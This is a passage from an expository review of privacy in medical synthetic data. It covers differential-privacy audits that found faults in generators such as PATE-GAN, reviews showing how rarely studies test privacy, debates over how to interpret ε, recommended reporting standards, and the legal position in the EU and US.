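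An older version of PrivBayes added too little noise, so its real ε was about twice the stated one. The strong attack proved an ε of at least 2.03 when the program claimed 1, and at least 3.92 when it claimed 2. At a claimed ε of 4, the attack still showed that the real value was higher, but not by how much. At 10 it found no fault, because the real value was far above the highest ε the audit could prove.

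Whether a test finds a violation can also depend on the training settings. Experts had reviewed the code and proof of DPWGAN for the contest and found no violation, but Annamalai and colleagues found one by training on groups of a single record. The stated ε was 0.1, and they proved an ε of 35.8. For small values of ε, the point at which training stopped depended on the exact number of records, so one extra record changed the length of the training. The program offered groups of one as a setting and stated a guarantee for it, although few people would train a GAN that way.

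### Six versions of PATE-GAN

PATE-GAN, in which noisy votes by many discriminators train the generator, is the most thoroughly audited private generator. In *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*, Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) examined six public implementations, three of them by some of the method's inventors, and found 19 privacy violations.

| Fault | Implementations affected |
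|---|---|
| No voting at all: a single discriminator sees every patient | 2 |
| The voting networks do not get separate groups of patients | 4 |
| The noise has the wrong form or size | 3 |
| The noise calculation uses a wrong value of δ | 2 |
| The privacy accountant contains an error | 3 |
| The program reads value ranges from the real data | 4 |
| The program uses the exact number of real records with each label | 1 |

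Many of these are ordinary programming mistakes. One program used Python's bitwise operator `^` where it needed the power operator `**`. Another divided the patients into groups correctly, but an indexing error gave every voting network the last group.

Ganev and colleagues then audited the programs on real medical data, the records of 858 women in the cervical cancer dataset. They looked for the most exposed patient among the 64 most isolated. They trained each program 1,000 times with her record and 1,000 times without it, at a stated ε of 1. The attacker saw only simple statistics of the synthetic data, such as each column's mean and maximum. For all six programs, the proven ε was well above 1. The highest value this audit could have proved was 4.7.

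Not all 19 violations weaken privacy. Two of the three accountant errors make the program overestimate its privacy loss, which reduces accuracy instead. One of these is the only violation listed for the SmartNoise version, yet that version also leaked more than it should. Ganev and colleagues suspect that the proof is flawed. PATE-GAN's analysis leaves out a condition that the original PATE theorem requires, and the two papers define the noise parameter in opposite ways. Correcting the code may therefore not be enough to make the guarantee hold.

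None of the six programs matched the accuracy in the original PATE-GAN paper. Averaged over four datasets, their advantage over guessing was between 25% and 77% smaller than the paper reported. The inventors' first program came within about 3% of the published results when Ganev and colleagues gave it the exact label counts from the training data. The privacy budget did not cover those counts, so the published results may have depended on information outside the guarantee. Ganev and colleagues reported the faults in June 2024, and by February 2025 nobody had fixed any of them.

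### Ranges and labels from the real data

The most common fault in these audits was that programs read value ranges or categories from the real data without adding noise, as Stadler and colleagues had found in PrivBayes and PATE-GAN. Annamalai and colleagues found this fault in four of the six programs they audited. For each of the four, an attacker who saw only the synthetic data could tell whether a chosen record had been in the training data, with an AUROC of at least 0.95.

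This fault affects medical data. Four of the PATE-GAN programs in the cervical cancer audit have it, as did the programs that Stadler and colleagues tested on data from Texas hospital patients. Hyland and colleagues introduced a closely related fault by copying labels from real patients.

A distance test would often miss the leak. In 24 experiments, Annamalai and colleagues' count-based attack detected 16 violations, while an attack based on the distance to the closest synthetic record detected 7. For the other nine violations, the distance attack did hardly better than guessing.

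### Shuffled groups

The usual accounting for DP-SGD assumes that the program forms each group by including each patient independently at random. Many programs instead shuffle the patients and divide the list into groups of equal size, which is faster. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (2024) describes the software library Opacus as a rare exception that does select patients independently.

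Shuffling removes some of the uncertainty that is treated as protection in the privacy accounting. With 100 groups, shuffling includes every patient exactly once in the first 100 steps, whereas independent selection leaves out about 37% of them.

*To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect in a simplified version of DP-SGD. Shuffling leaked substantially more than the stated ε in about two-thirds of the 101 combinations of settings taken from two well-known studies of private image and language models. In the worst case, the stated ε was 3 and the real ε was at least 12.7.

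This worst case assumes an attacker who controls the gradient of every other record, which no outsider could do. They also tried an attacker who controls only the canary and one other record in each group, against a small network trained on 10,000 pictures of clothes. With groups of 100 and a stated ε of 1, they proved an ε of 3.46. With groups of 1,000 they got 0.96, which is not a violation, though they think many more runs might reveal one. If the stated guarantee was meant to cover the strongest attacker, it is false for both group sizes, but there is little evidence that a realistic attacker could exploit the difference.

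None of these models was medical. Medical generators probably have the same fault, but this is unconfirmed. Hyland and colleagues, Chin-Cheong and colleagues, and Dhaif and colleagues all measured training in epochs, which suggests that they shuffled the data, but people also use "epoch" loosely when they draw batches at random.

### Tuning at no recorded cost

Developers usually train a private generator several times, with different noise levels, clipping limits and network sizes, and keep the version that works best on real patient data. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that the stated (ε, δ) usually covers only the final run.

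25 runs at ε = 1 add up to an ε of about 5.4 under the accounting used earlier for tables of counts. This is the limit for a hospital that publishes the results of all 25. Publishing only the best version normally reveals much less, but it still reveals something because the choice of version depends on the patients' data. If including one patient with a rare disease makes version 7 score higher than version 12, the release of version 7 is a small clue that this patient was in the data.

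Some medical studies have this fault. Hyland and colleagues, Chin-Cheong and colleagues and, for one of their warfarin formulas, Wu and colleagues left such choices out of the budget, but the SPRINT study counted its choice of epochs. The extra leakage is probably small in most cases, but nobody has measured it for a medical generator. An ordinary audit would miss it, and to include it, auditors would have to repeat the whole search for good settings in every run.

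### Layers that mix patients

DP-SGD relies on each patient's record affecting only that patient's gradient. Batch normalisation, a common component of image networks, violates this assumption because it rescales the values inside the network by their mean and standard deviation over the current group of records.

Suppose three patients in a group have heart rates of 60, 70 and 80. After rescaling, these become −1.2, 0 and 1.2. If a fourth patient with a heart rate of 190 joins the group, the first three values become −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4. Those patients' gradients change too, although their heart rates have not. Clipping still limits each gradient to length C, but one extra patient can alter all of them. In a group of 100, the sum could in theory change by up to 199C (C for the new gradient and 2C for each of the other 99), while the program adds only enough noise for a change of C.

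In a GAN, such a layer causes a problem in the discriminator but not in the generator, which never receives real records. Language models have a similar problem if developers pack several short notes into one training example to save computing time. If the program treats the packed text as a single record, words from one patient's note can affect what the model learns from another's. Ponomareva and colleagues advise against packing with standard DP software.

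No audit has found either problem in a medical generator, so for now they are only possible there.

### Better software and weaker attackers

Several of these faults have known remedies. Opacus can pick groups at random, as the accounting assumes, and *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a practical way to do this with very large datasets. Developers who prefer to shuffle can add more noise. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) proposes a "privacy debugger" that programmers can use while writing the code. It examines the program's internal workings, because tests that use only inputs and outputs work poorly on long chains of different components.

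Auditors found faults even in Synthcity and SmartNoise, two popular packages with more than 4,500 downloads a month each. Synthcity's version of DPWGAN reused the same random seed, so its noise was not random. Hazy's version of PrivBayes began to warn users about value ranges after Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem.

The other defence is that real attackers are much weaker than those in the strictest audits. *Empirical Privacy Evaluations of Generative and Predictive Machine Learning Models* (Hafner and Sun, 2024), a review of such tests for statistical agencies and healthcare providers, notes that an attacker usually has to know how the hospital built its generator, and that the strongest attackers also see every gradient during training. A hospital that publishes one file of synthetic data and deletes the generator reveals neither its method nor the gradients. The results for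 MST and DPWGAN support this defence, since an attacker with only the synthetic data had no measurable success at ε = 4.

But those results come from programs whose noise worked roughly as intended. In the cervical cancer audit, and in all four programs that read ranges from the real data, the attack succeeded with only the synthetic data. The defence also assumes that nobody outside the hospital can use the generator. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026) reports that commercial products typically restricted access in this way until about 2022, but that newer ones increasingly let customers query the trained model, request particular kinds of record and draw as many datasets as they like.

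## How many studies test privacy, and what a release should have to show, from 2024

Faults like these are found only by testing a generator, which most medical studies of synthetic data have not done. For *A Scoping Review of Privacy and Utility Metrics in Medical Synthetic Data*, Kaabachi, Despraz and colleagues searched two medical databases for studies from January 2018 to July 2024. They found 73 that had generated synthetic tables of health data and evaluated them in some way. In 67 of the 73, protecting privacy was at least part of the purpose.

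### Most studies test only usefulness

Of the 73 studies, 70 tested utility. In the October 2024 version of the review, the text says that 31 of the 67 studies with a privacy aim (46%) tested privacy, but a chart that breaks down the same 67 gives only 27 (40%).

| | Tested privacy | Did not test privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Generator without a formal guarantee | 25 | 34 |
| Generator with a formal guarantee (DP) | 2 | 6 |

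The two counts would agree if the chart had mistakenly swapped the two values in its second row, since 25 and 6 make 31. Either way, more than half of the studies that aimed to protect privacy never checked whether they had. The discrepancy matters more for DP, because either two or six of the eight studies with private generators ran a test, depending on which count is right.

The real share may be even lower, because Kaabachi and colleagues left out 11 reports that evaluated neither utility nor privacy. If all 11 aimed to protect privacy, the share that tested it falls to between 35% and 40%.

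The tests were also mostly weak. The review counts 37 uses of a privacy test, compared with 216 of a utility test and three of a fairness test. Twenty-eight of the 37 concerned membership. These compared synthetic records with held-out ones, measured distances to real records or looked for matches. A dataset can pass such tests and still leak private information. Kaabachi and colleagues contrast these tests with the shadow-model attacks that computer scientists use. Some studies used the same kind of distance to score both utility and privacy, so a generator could improve one score only by worsening the other.

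Privacy testing is no more common in studies of patient histories. Miletic and Sariyar reviewed 115 such studies. Only 30% reported any measure of privacy, and about 6% used DP, often without stating its parameters.

### Missing numbers in studies that use DP

Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed 74 studies up to March 2025, mostly of classifiers, and found that many do not give enough detail to interpret the privacy guarantee. Many leave out δ. The reviewers could not identify the privacy accountant for eight of the 29 entries in their main table of DP-SGD studies, and their table of other DP methods lists none for 18 of 33. Some of those 18 may not have needed one, because a procedure that uses the data only once has no repeated privacy losses to add up. But DP-SGD uses the data thousands of times, so readers cannot check its ε without knowing the accountant. The reviewers could give results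 at two levels of ε for only 17 studies.

The review's table of attacks has 19 entries. Nine are for membership inference, and most of the rest are for reconstructing training data from a model or its gradients. Comparison with the review's other tables shows that private medical generators have rarely been attacked. Of the seven listed studies whose task is data generation, only the study of a tabular generator by Sun and colleagues appears in the attack table. LDP-GAN, which the review files under data release, also appears there. It uses local DP, which adds noise to each patient's record before training, and the review cites it as evidence that such noise may not withstand an attack.

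The review wrongly lists the SPRINT generator as a classifier, but the table of attacks correctly omits it because Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues report no attack on it. Chin-Cheong and colleagues and Torfi and colleagues also report no attacks on their generators.

The value of δ should be well below 1/n, where n is the size of the dataset, although the review calls a δ of at most 1/n best practice.

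Queries to a DP-trained model are post-processing and use no privacy budget, as the review's own section on theory correctly explains. Yet the review also warns that every query uses up budget, and advises hospitals to reject queries once it is gone. A hospital that followed this advice could shut down a private generator for no reason. Limits on queries may still slow an attacker if the guarantee is weak or the code is faulty, but they don't change ε.

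### What thirteen experts agreed on

One reason for the lack of testing may be that researchers had not agreed on how to do it. Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025), in *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, sought agreement among a panel of 13 privacy researchers. Between February and November 2024, the panel commented on a report and then anonymously scored 11 statements over three rounds, until the scores stopped changing. It reached agreement on ten. The panel consisted of technical experts and included no patients. The laboratory that led the study has a spin-off company that sells privacy assessments.

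The panel rejected distance scores as sufficient evidence of privacy on their own and recommended measuring membership and attribute inference instead. Much of its advice is about mistakes that make these measurements understate or overstate the privacy risk.

An attacker who knows only some columns can be more dangerous than one who knows them all, although the opposite is commonly assumed. Pilgram and colleagues took ten health datasets with 20 columns each, trained a generator on 10,000 records from each, and simulated an attacker who looks for exact matches between known people and synthetic records. They tried all 1,048,575 combinations of columns. The attack did much worse with all 20 than with the best smaller sets, because a synthetic record rarely matches a real one on everything. The panel therefore wants hospitals to decide which columns an attacker could plausibly know and to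 test combinations of those. Two of its 13 members disagreed, partly because any column might be known to somebody. The problem is specific to exact matching, since a shadow-model attack can use every column without needing a perfect match.

Another mistake is to test a different threat from the one described. Suppose a hospital releases synthetic data based on 1,000 of the 2,172 young people with HIV in a city of 322,835 young people, the numbers Pilgram and colleagues used in a simulation. The threat usually described is that an attacker discovers someone's HIV status by finding out that they were in the data, but the usual test draws its targets from the 2,172, whose status the attacker already knows. Guessing that one of them is in the data is right 46% of the time, while the same guess about a random young person in the city is right 0.3% of the time, so a result from the first group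 is weak evidence about the second.

To allow for guessing, the panel wants studies to report attack success relative to a baseline. The usual score, F1, combines precision (the share of the attacker's "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of members the attacker finds). The relative score is

F_rel = (F1 − F_naive) / (1 − F_naive),

where F_naive is the score of an attacker who doesn't use the synthetic data. In the example with 2,172 people, calling everyone a member gives an F_naive of 0.63. An attack with an F1 of 0.70 then has an F_rel of 0.19. Pilgram and colleagues proposed 0.2 as a reference point for deciding whether a release is safe enough, and this was the one statement on which the panel remained uncertain.

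A serious weakness of F_rel is that it can be low even when an attack exposes some patients. Suppose an attacker can identify ten of the 1,000 members with certainty and knows nothing about the rest. If the attacker names only those ten, precision is 100% but recall is 1%, so F1 is 0.02 and F_rel is far below zero. By this measure the attack has failed, although ten patients have lost their privacy. A hospital should therefore also report how many members an attack finds at a very low false alarm rate.

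A similar objection applies to the panel's advice that studies measure the risk for all records rather than for a subset chosen as vulnerable. The panel is right that such a subset may miss the people most at risk, but Meeus and colleagues found that attacks on random people can make a leaking generator look almost safe, and that the best attacks may take months to run on everyone. A practical compromise is to run a fast attack on every record, look at the highest scores as well as the average, and use the slow attacks on the most isolated records and those with high scores.

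For attribute inference, the panel wants studies to compare people in the training data with similar people outside it. If an attacker predicts a diagnosis with an AUROC of 0.9 for members and 0.6 for outsiders, the gap suggests a leak. If the AUROC is 0.9 for both groups, the attacker has learned something about medicine in general. The panel would count a gap as a problem only if the predictions for members are also accurate enough to be useful.

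### A proof, a test or both

The panel also agreed that ε adequately measures risk only when it is close to zero, and that private synthetic data need the same tests as other synthetic data. Two of the 13 members were unsure about this. Other researchers disagree about what a hospital should have to show before it releases synthetic data.

Ganev and De Cristofaro consider a formal guarantee most important. Testing a generator with attacks can reveal leaks, but failing to find a leak doesn't prove there isn't one. DP also limits attacks that nobody has invented yet. This is a strong argument for using DP on data that a hospital intends to publish, because the hospital can't take back a file once people have downloaded it. They conclude that synthetic data without further protection should not count as anonymous, but that DP can make such data anonymous if developers apply it properly.

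That last condition is the weak point, as the audits of six PATE-GAN programs showed. Kaabachi and colleagues therefore recommend both DP and a privacy evaluation for public releases, and the panel's statement in effect does the same. Ganev helped run those audits, so the disagreement is mainly about emphasis.

A third group would accept measured risk without DP. Zhumagambetov and colleagues, whose attacks failed on generators trained on more than about 500 intensive-care stays, argue that DP would only make such data less useful. Kaabachi and colleagues say that DP gives stronger protection than privacy requires in practice and often greatly reduces accuracy. In *Addressing the Challenges in Using Synthetic Data for Health Research*, Baschet, Marque and colleagues (2026) propose minimum standards for heart research that include tests with membership and attribute attacks but not DP.

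The choice depends partly on whether the release must protect patients with unusual diseases or only the average patient. Testing a large dataset with good attacks can provide reasonable evidence that an attacker learns nothing about the average patient. It usually can't do the same for a patient with an unusual disease, because few studies have run strong attacks on such people. The choice also depends on who receives the data, since fifty researchers who have signed an agreement are less of a threat than anyone who can download the data. For a public release, a guarantee and an attack together are clearly better than either alone, because the proof covers attacks nobody has tried and the attack may expose a mistake in the proof or the code.

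A test should also match what the hospital releases. Ganev and De Cristofaro argue for judging the trained generator and not only one dataset it produced, because customers can now often use the generator directly. Suppose a generator without DP reproduces a certain patient in one of every 20 datasets. A test of a single dataset will miss this 95% of the time, but a customer who draws 100 datasets will almost certainly receive a copy. The panel recommends reporting results both for single datasets and across several from the same generator, and suggests that ten may be enough, though a test of ten would still miss this patient 60% of the time.

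### Does a very large ε protect anyone?

The case for large values of ε comes mainly from medical imaging. Ziller, Mueller and colleagues argue that patients worry less about membership inference than about someone rebuilding their scans (*Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*, 2023, later published as *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*). Membership inference has to reveal only one bit, yes or no, whereas a scan contains millions. Preventing reconstruction might therefore take much less noise.

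They trained networks on three datasets: 1.3 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images, 10,000 photographs of skin lesions, and 131 CT scans in which the network had to mark liver tumours. For each ε, they calculated the highest possible success rate of an attacker who already has the target image and only needs to match it to the model. They also ran a real attack, in which the attacker can manipulate the model during training but doesn't know the images. In the table, scores on the first two datasets range from 0% for guessing to 100% for perfect predictions. The tumour score measures how well the marked area overlaps with the real tumour.

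| | ε = 8 | ε = 20 or 32 | ε of a billion or more | No DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT, MRI and ultrasound: score | 68.8% | 70.0% | 70.8% | 71.8% |
| Limit for the strongest attacker | 0.04% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| Skin photographs: score | 37.5% | 42.8% | 52.0% | 51.7% |
| Limit for the strongest attacker | 1.2% | 22% | 100% | 100% |
| Liver tumours: score | 3.0% | 5.6% | 29.7% | 28.4% |
| Limit for the strongest attacker | 18% | 74% | 100% | 100% |
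| Images rebuilt in the real attack (all datasets) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At an ε of a billion or more, the formal guarantee is worthless, yet the real attack rebuilt none of the images, whereas without DP it rebuilt all of them. The networks were about as accurate as those trained without DP. For liver tumours, an ε of 8 or 20 made the network useless, so the realistic alternative to a huge ε was no DP at all. Ziller and colleagues conclude that training on sensitive data without any DP is negligent.

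This is good evidence that a little noise is much better than none, but not that an ε of a billion is safe. The last row covers only one attack, though one of the strongest available, and counts an image as rebuilt only if it is more than 80% similar to the original by a standard measure. A blurred scan that still showed the tumour might not count. Membership inference also matters if everyone in the dataset has the same disease, because identifying someone as a member then reveals their diagnosis.

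The results also don't carry over directly to generators. An attacker has to reconstruct images from a classifier's diagnoses, whereas a diffusion model produces images itself, and Dar and colleagues found copies of real scans in its ordinary output. The earlier experiments with secrets planted in GPT-2's training data and with a face generator suggest that DP can help generators even when its formal guarantee is too weak to matter. But neither used medical data, and nobody appears to have tested whether a medical diffusion model trained at a very large ε still copies its training scans.

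### Turning ε into other risks

Better mathematics can settle part of the argument about values of ε around 10. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, show that one formula limits the risk of attribute inference, reconstruction and re-identification. In re-identification, the attacker finds a description that fits only the target's record in the dataset.

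In each case, the attacker would have some chance of success without the release, called the baseline. If an attacker could name a patient's exact diagnosis 1% of the time by always guessing the most common one, the baseline is 1%. The formula treats this baseline like the false-positive rate in membership inference. Without the patient's record, the output contains nothing specific to that patient, so the attack succeeds only at the baseline rate. DP limits how much the record can change the probability of any result, including a successful attack. For an ordinary (ε, δ) guarantee, this gives

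success ≤ e^ε × baseline + δ.

Kulynych and colleagues get a tighter limit by using the whole trade-off curve of the procedure, which gives the best true-positive rate an attacker can reach at every false-positive rate. A single pair of ε and δ describes only part of that curve. If the noise is Gaussian, as it may be when a hospital adds noise to tables of counts, the limit becomes

success ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(baseline) + μ),

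where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and μ is the number that describes the curve in an audit. At δ = 0.00001, an ε of 1, 4 or 10 corresponds to a μ of about 0.27, 0.93 or 2.0. The table compares the limits.

| Baseline | ε = 1, ordinary formula | ε = 1, Gaussian curve | ε = 4, ordinary formula | ε = 4, Gaussian curve | ε = 10, ordinary formula | ε = 10, Gaussian curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
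| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.55% | 0.26% | no useful limit | 4.3% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 2.0% | 55% | 8.1% | no useful limit | 37% |
| 10% | 27% | 16% | no useful limit | 36% | no useful limit | 76% |

The two methods mostly give similar limits at ε = 1, but only the Gaussian curve still gives a useful limit at ε = 10. Under that limit, an attacker with a 1% chance of guessing a diagnosis could raise it to at most 37%. That is still a large increase, so an ε of 10 does not give strong protection even with the better formula.

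The curve also shows why ε alone can mislead. Kulynych and colleagues analysed the state-level data from the 2020 American census, which have an ε of 10.6 at a δ of 0.0000000001. The ordinary analysis puts an attacker's maximum gain over the baseline at more than 99 percentage points, an earlier improved method puts it at 73, and theirs puts it at 52, which corresponds to a μ of about 1.4. Despite its higher ε, the census therefore gives stronger protection than a release with Gaussian noise and an ε of 10 at δ = 0.00001, because its δ is much smaller.

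They add that for a disease found in one person in 10,000, the attacker would gain almost nothing. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because someone who declares everybody healthy is already right 99.99% of the time, and no attack could do much better by that measure. The people who need protection are those who have the disease, and under the same curve, an attacker who accepts a 1% false alarm rate could correctly identify up to 18% of them.

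Developers can also choose an acceptable risk first, then use the method to add just enough noise to meet it. Kulynych and colleagues needed about 20% less noise than with earlier methods for the same level of risk, entirely because of a better proof. In one test, this raised a language model's accuracy at judging whether texts were positive or negative from 52% to 70%. They have released software that does the calculation.

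The panel's claim that only an ε close to zero can be interpreted therefore looks too strong. One of its members, Jean Louis Raisaro, is also an author of the new formula. But the panel's practical advice still holds, because the formula calculates risk from the stated ε, which is right only if the code is correct and the unit of privacy covers the whole patient.

### What a study should report

Mohammadi and colleagues want every study to state ε, δ and the accountant, and to compare private and non-private results at several values of ε. Baschet and colleagues ask for three kinds of test: whether the synthetic data resemble the real data, whether they work for the intended task, and whether they withstand attacks. Neither list would catch all the faults that auditors have found. A fuller one would include the following:

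- *The guarantee.* Give ε and δ for a whole patient, the largest number of records any patient has, and whether the definition adds a record or replaces one. If possible, publish the trade-off curve or enough detail to calculate it.
- *The training.* Give the noise level, clipping limit, number of steps, expected group size, the way the program forms groups, the accountant, and the software and its version. Anyone can then recalculate ε, which is how the mismatch in the brain tumour study came to light.
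- *Every other use of real data.* List where value ranges, categories, labels, prompts and training settings came from, and what each cost in privacy budget. Name any data used for pretraining and say whose records they contain.
- *The release.* Say whether outsiders will get one file, many files or access to the generator, and whether they will see any scores calculated from the real data.
- *The attacks.* Describe what the attacker knows, how the researchers chose the targets, and how many members the attack finds at a low false alarm rate. Run the same attack on the real data to show that it can work at all.
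- *Utility.* Compare private synthetic data with real data, with the same generator without DP and, for tables, with a method based on noisy counts. Repeat the training several times, and give results for small groups of patients separately.
- *The intended use.* Baschet and colleagues distinguish data that stand in for real records from simulations of things nobody has observed, such as a new treatment. A dataset that is good for one purpose may be useless for the other.

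Reporting most of this takes a page or two, and the developers need the information anyway. The attacks and repeated training runs take the most work. Among the medical generators described so far, Ahmed's comes closest to this standard, with a privacy guarantee for whole patients, a record of privacy losses, attacks, and a comparison with a count-based method. But its patient data came from a simulator, so nobody yet knows how well it would work in a hospital.

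### The law in Europe and the United States

Neither the EU nor the United States requires DP for synthetic health data or sets a limit on ε. Baschet and colleagues reported in July 2026 that they had found no clear legislation specifically about synthetic data in health care.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable living person. Training a generator on patient records therefore falls under the law, and the generator's output is exempt only if it is anonymous, which depends on the circumstances. As Ganev and De Cristofaro explain, European guidance names three risks that anonymisation has to reduce: singling out a person, linking records about the same person, and inferring facts about someone. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, has said that anyone assessing whether an AI model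 is anonymous should consider direct access to the model and the best current attacks.

Ganev and De Cristofaro argue that DP can meet this standard and that distance scores can't. They match each legal risk to a type of attack, but this is their own interpretation, and they acknowledge that neither the law nor researchers have set a success rate at which data stop being anonymous. European institutions have not been consistent. The European Commission's research centre has said that synthetic data make attacks "virtually impossible", and the Commission has used distance scores to assess synthetic records of cancer patients.

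In the United States, HIPAA allows hospitals to share health data freely once they have de-identified them. They can either remove 18 listed types of identifier or obtain an expert's finding that the risk of identification is very small. Removing the identifiers doesn't test whether a generator has memorised any patient's data. An expert could consider DP or the results of attacks, but HIPAA requires neither.

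Regulators in Britain, Singapore and South Korea have been more explicit. All three say that synthetic data can still carry a privacy risk and that organisations should assess it. Pilgram quotes their guidance in *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, a talk about the panel's work.

A dataset that is private enough to share may still not count as medical evidence. Baschet and colleagues report that, as of 2025, regulators did not broadly accept synthetic data as sufficient evidence for approving a treatment or device, and required researchers to confirm findings from synthetic data on real patients. The European Medicines Agency discussed synthetic data in a 2024 paper on AI but set no criteria for accepting synthetic data as evidence on their own.
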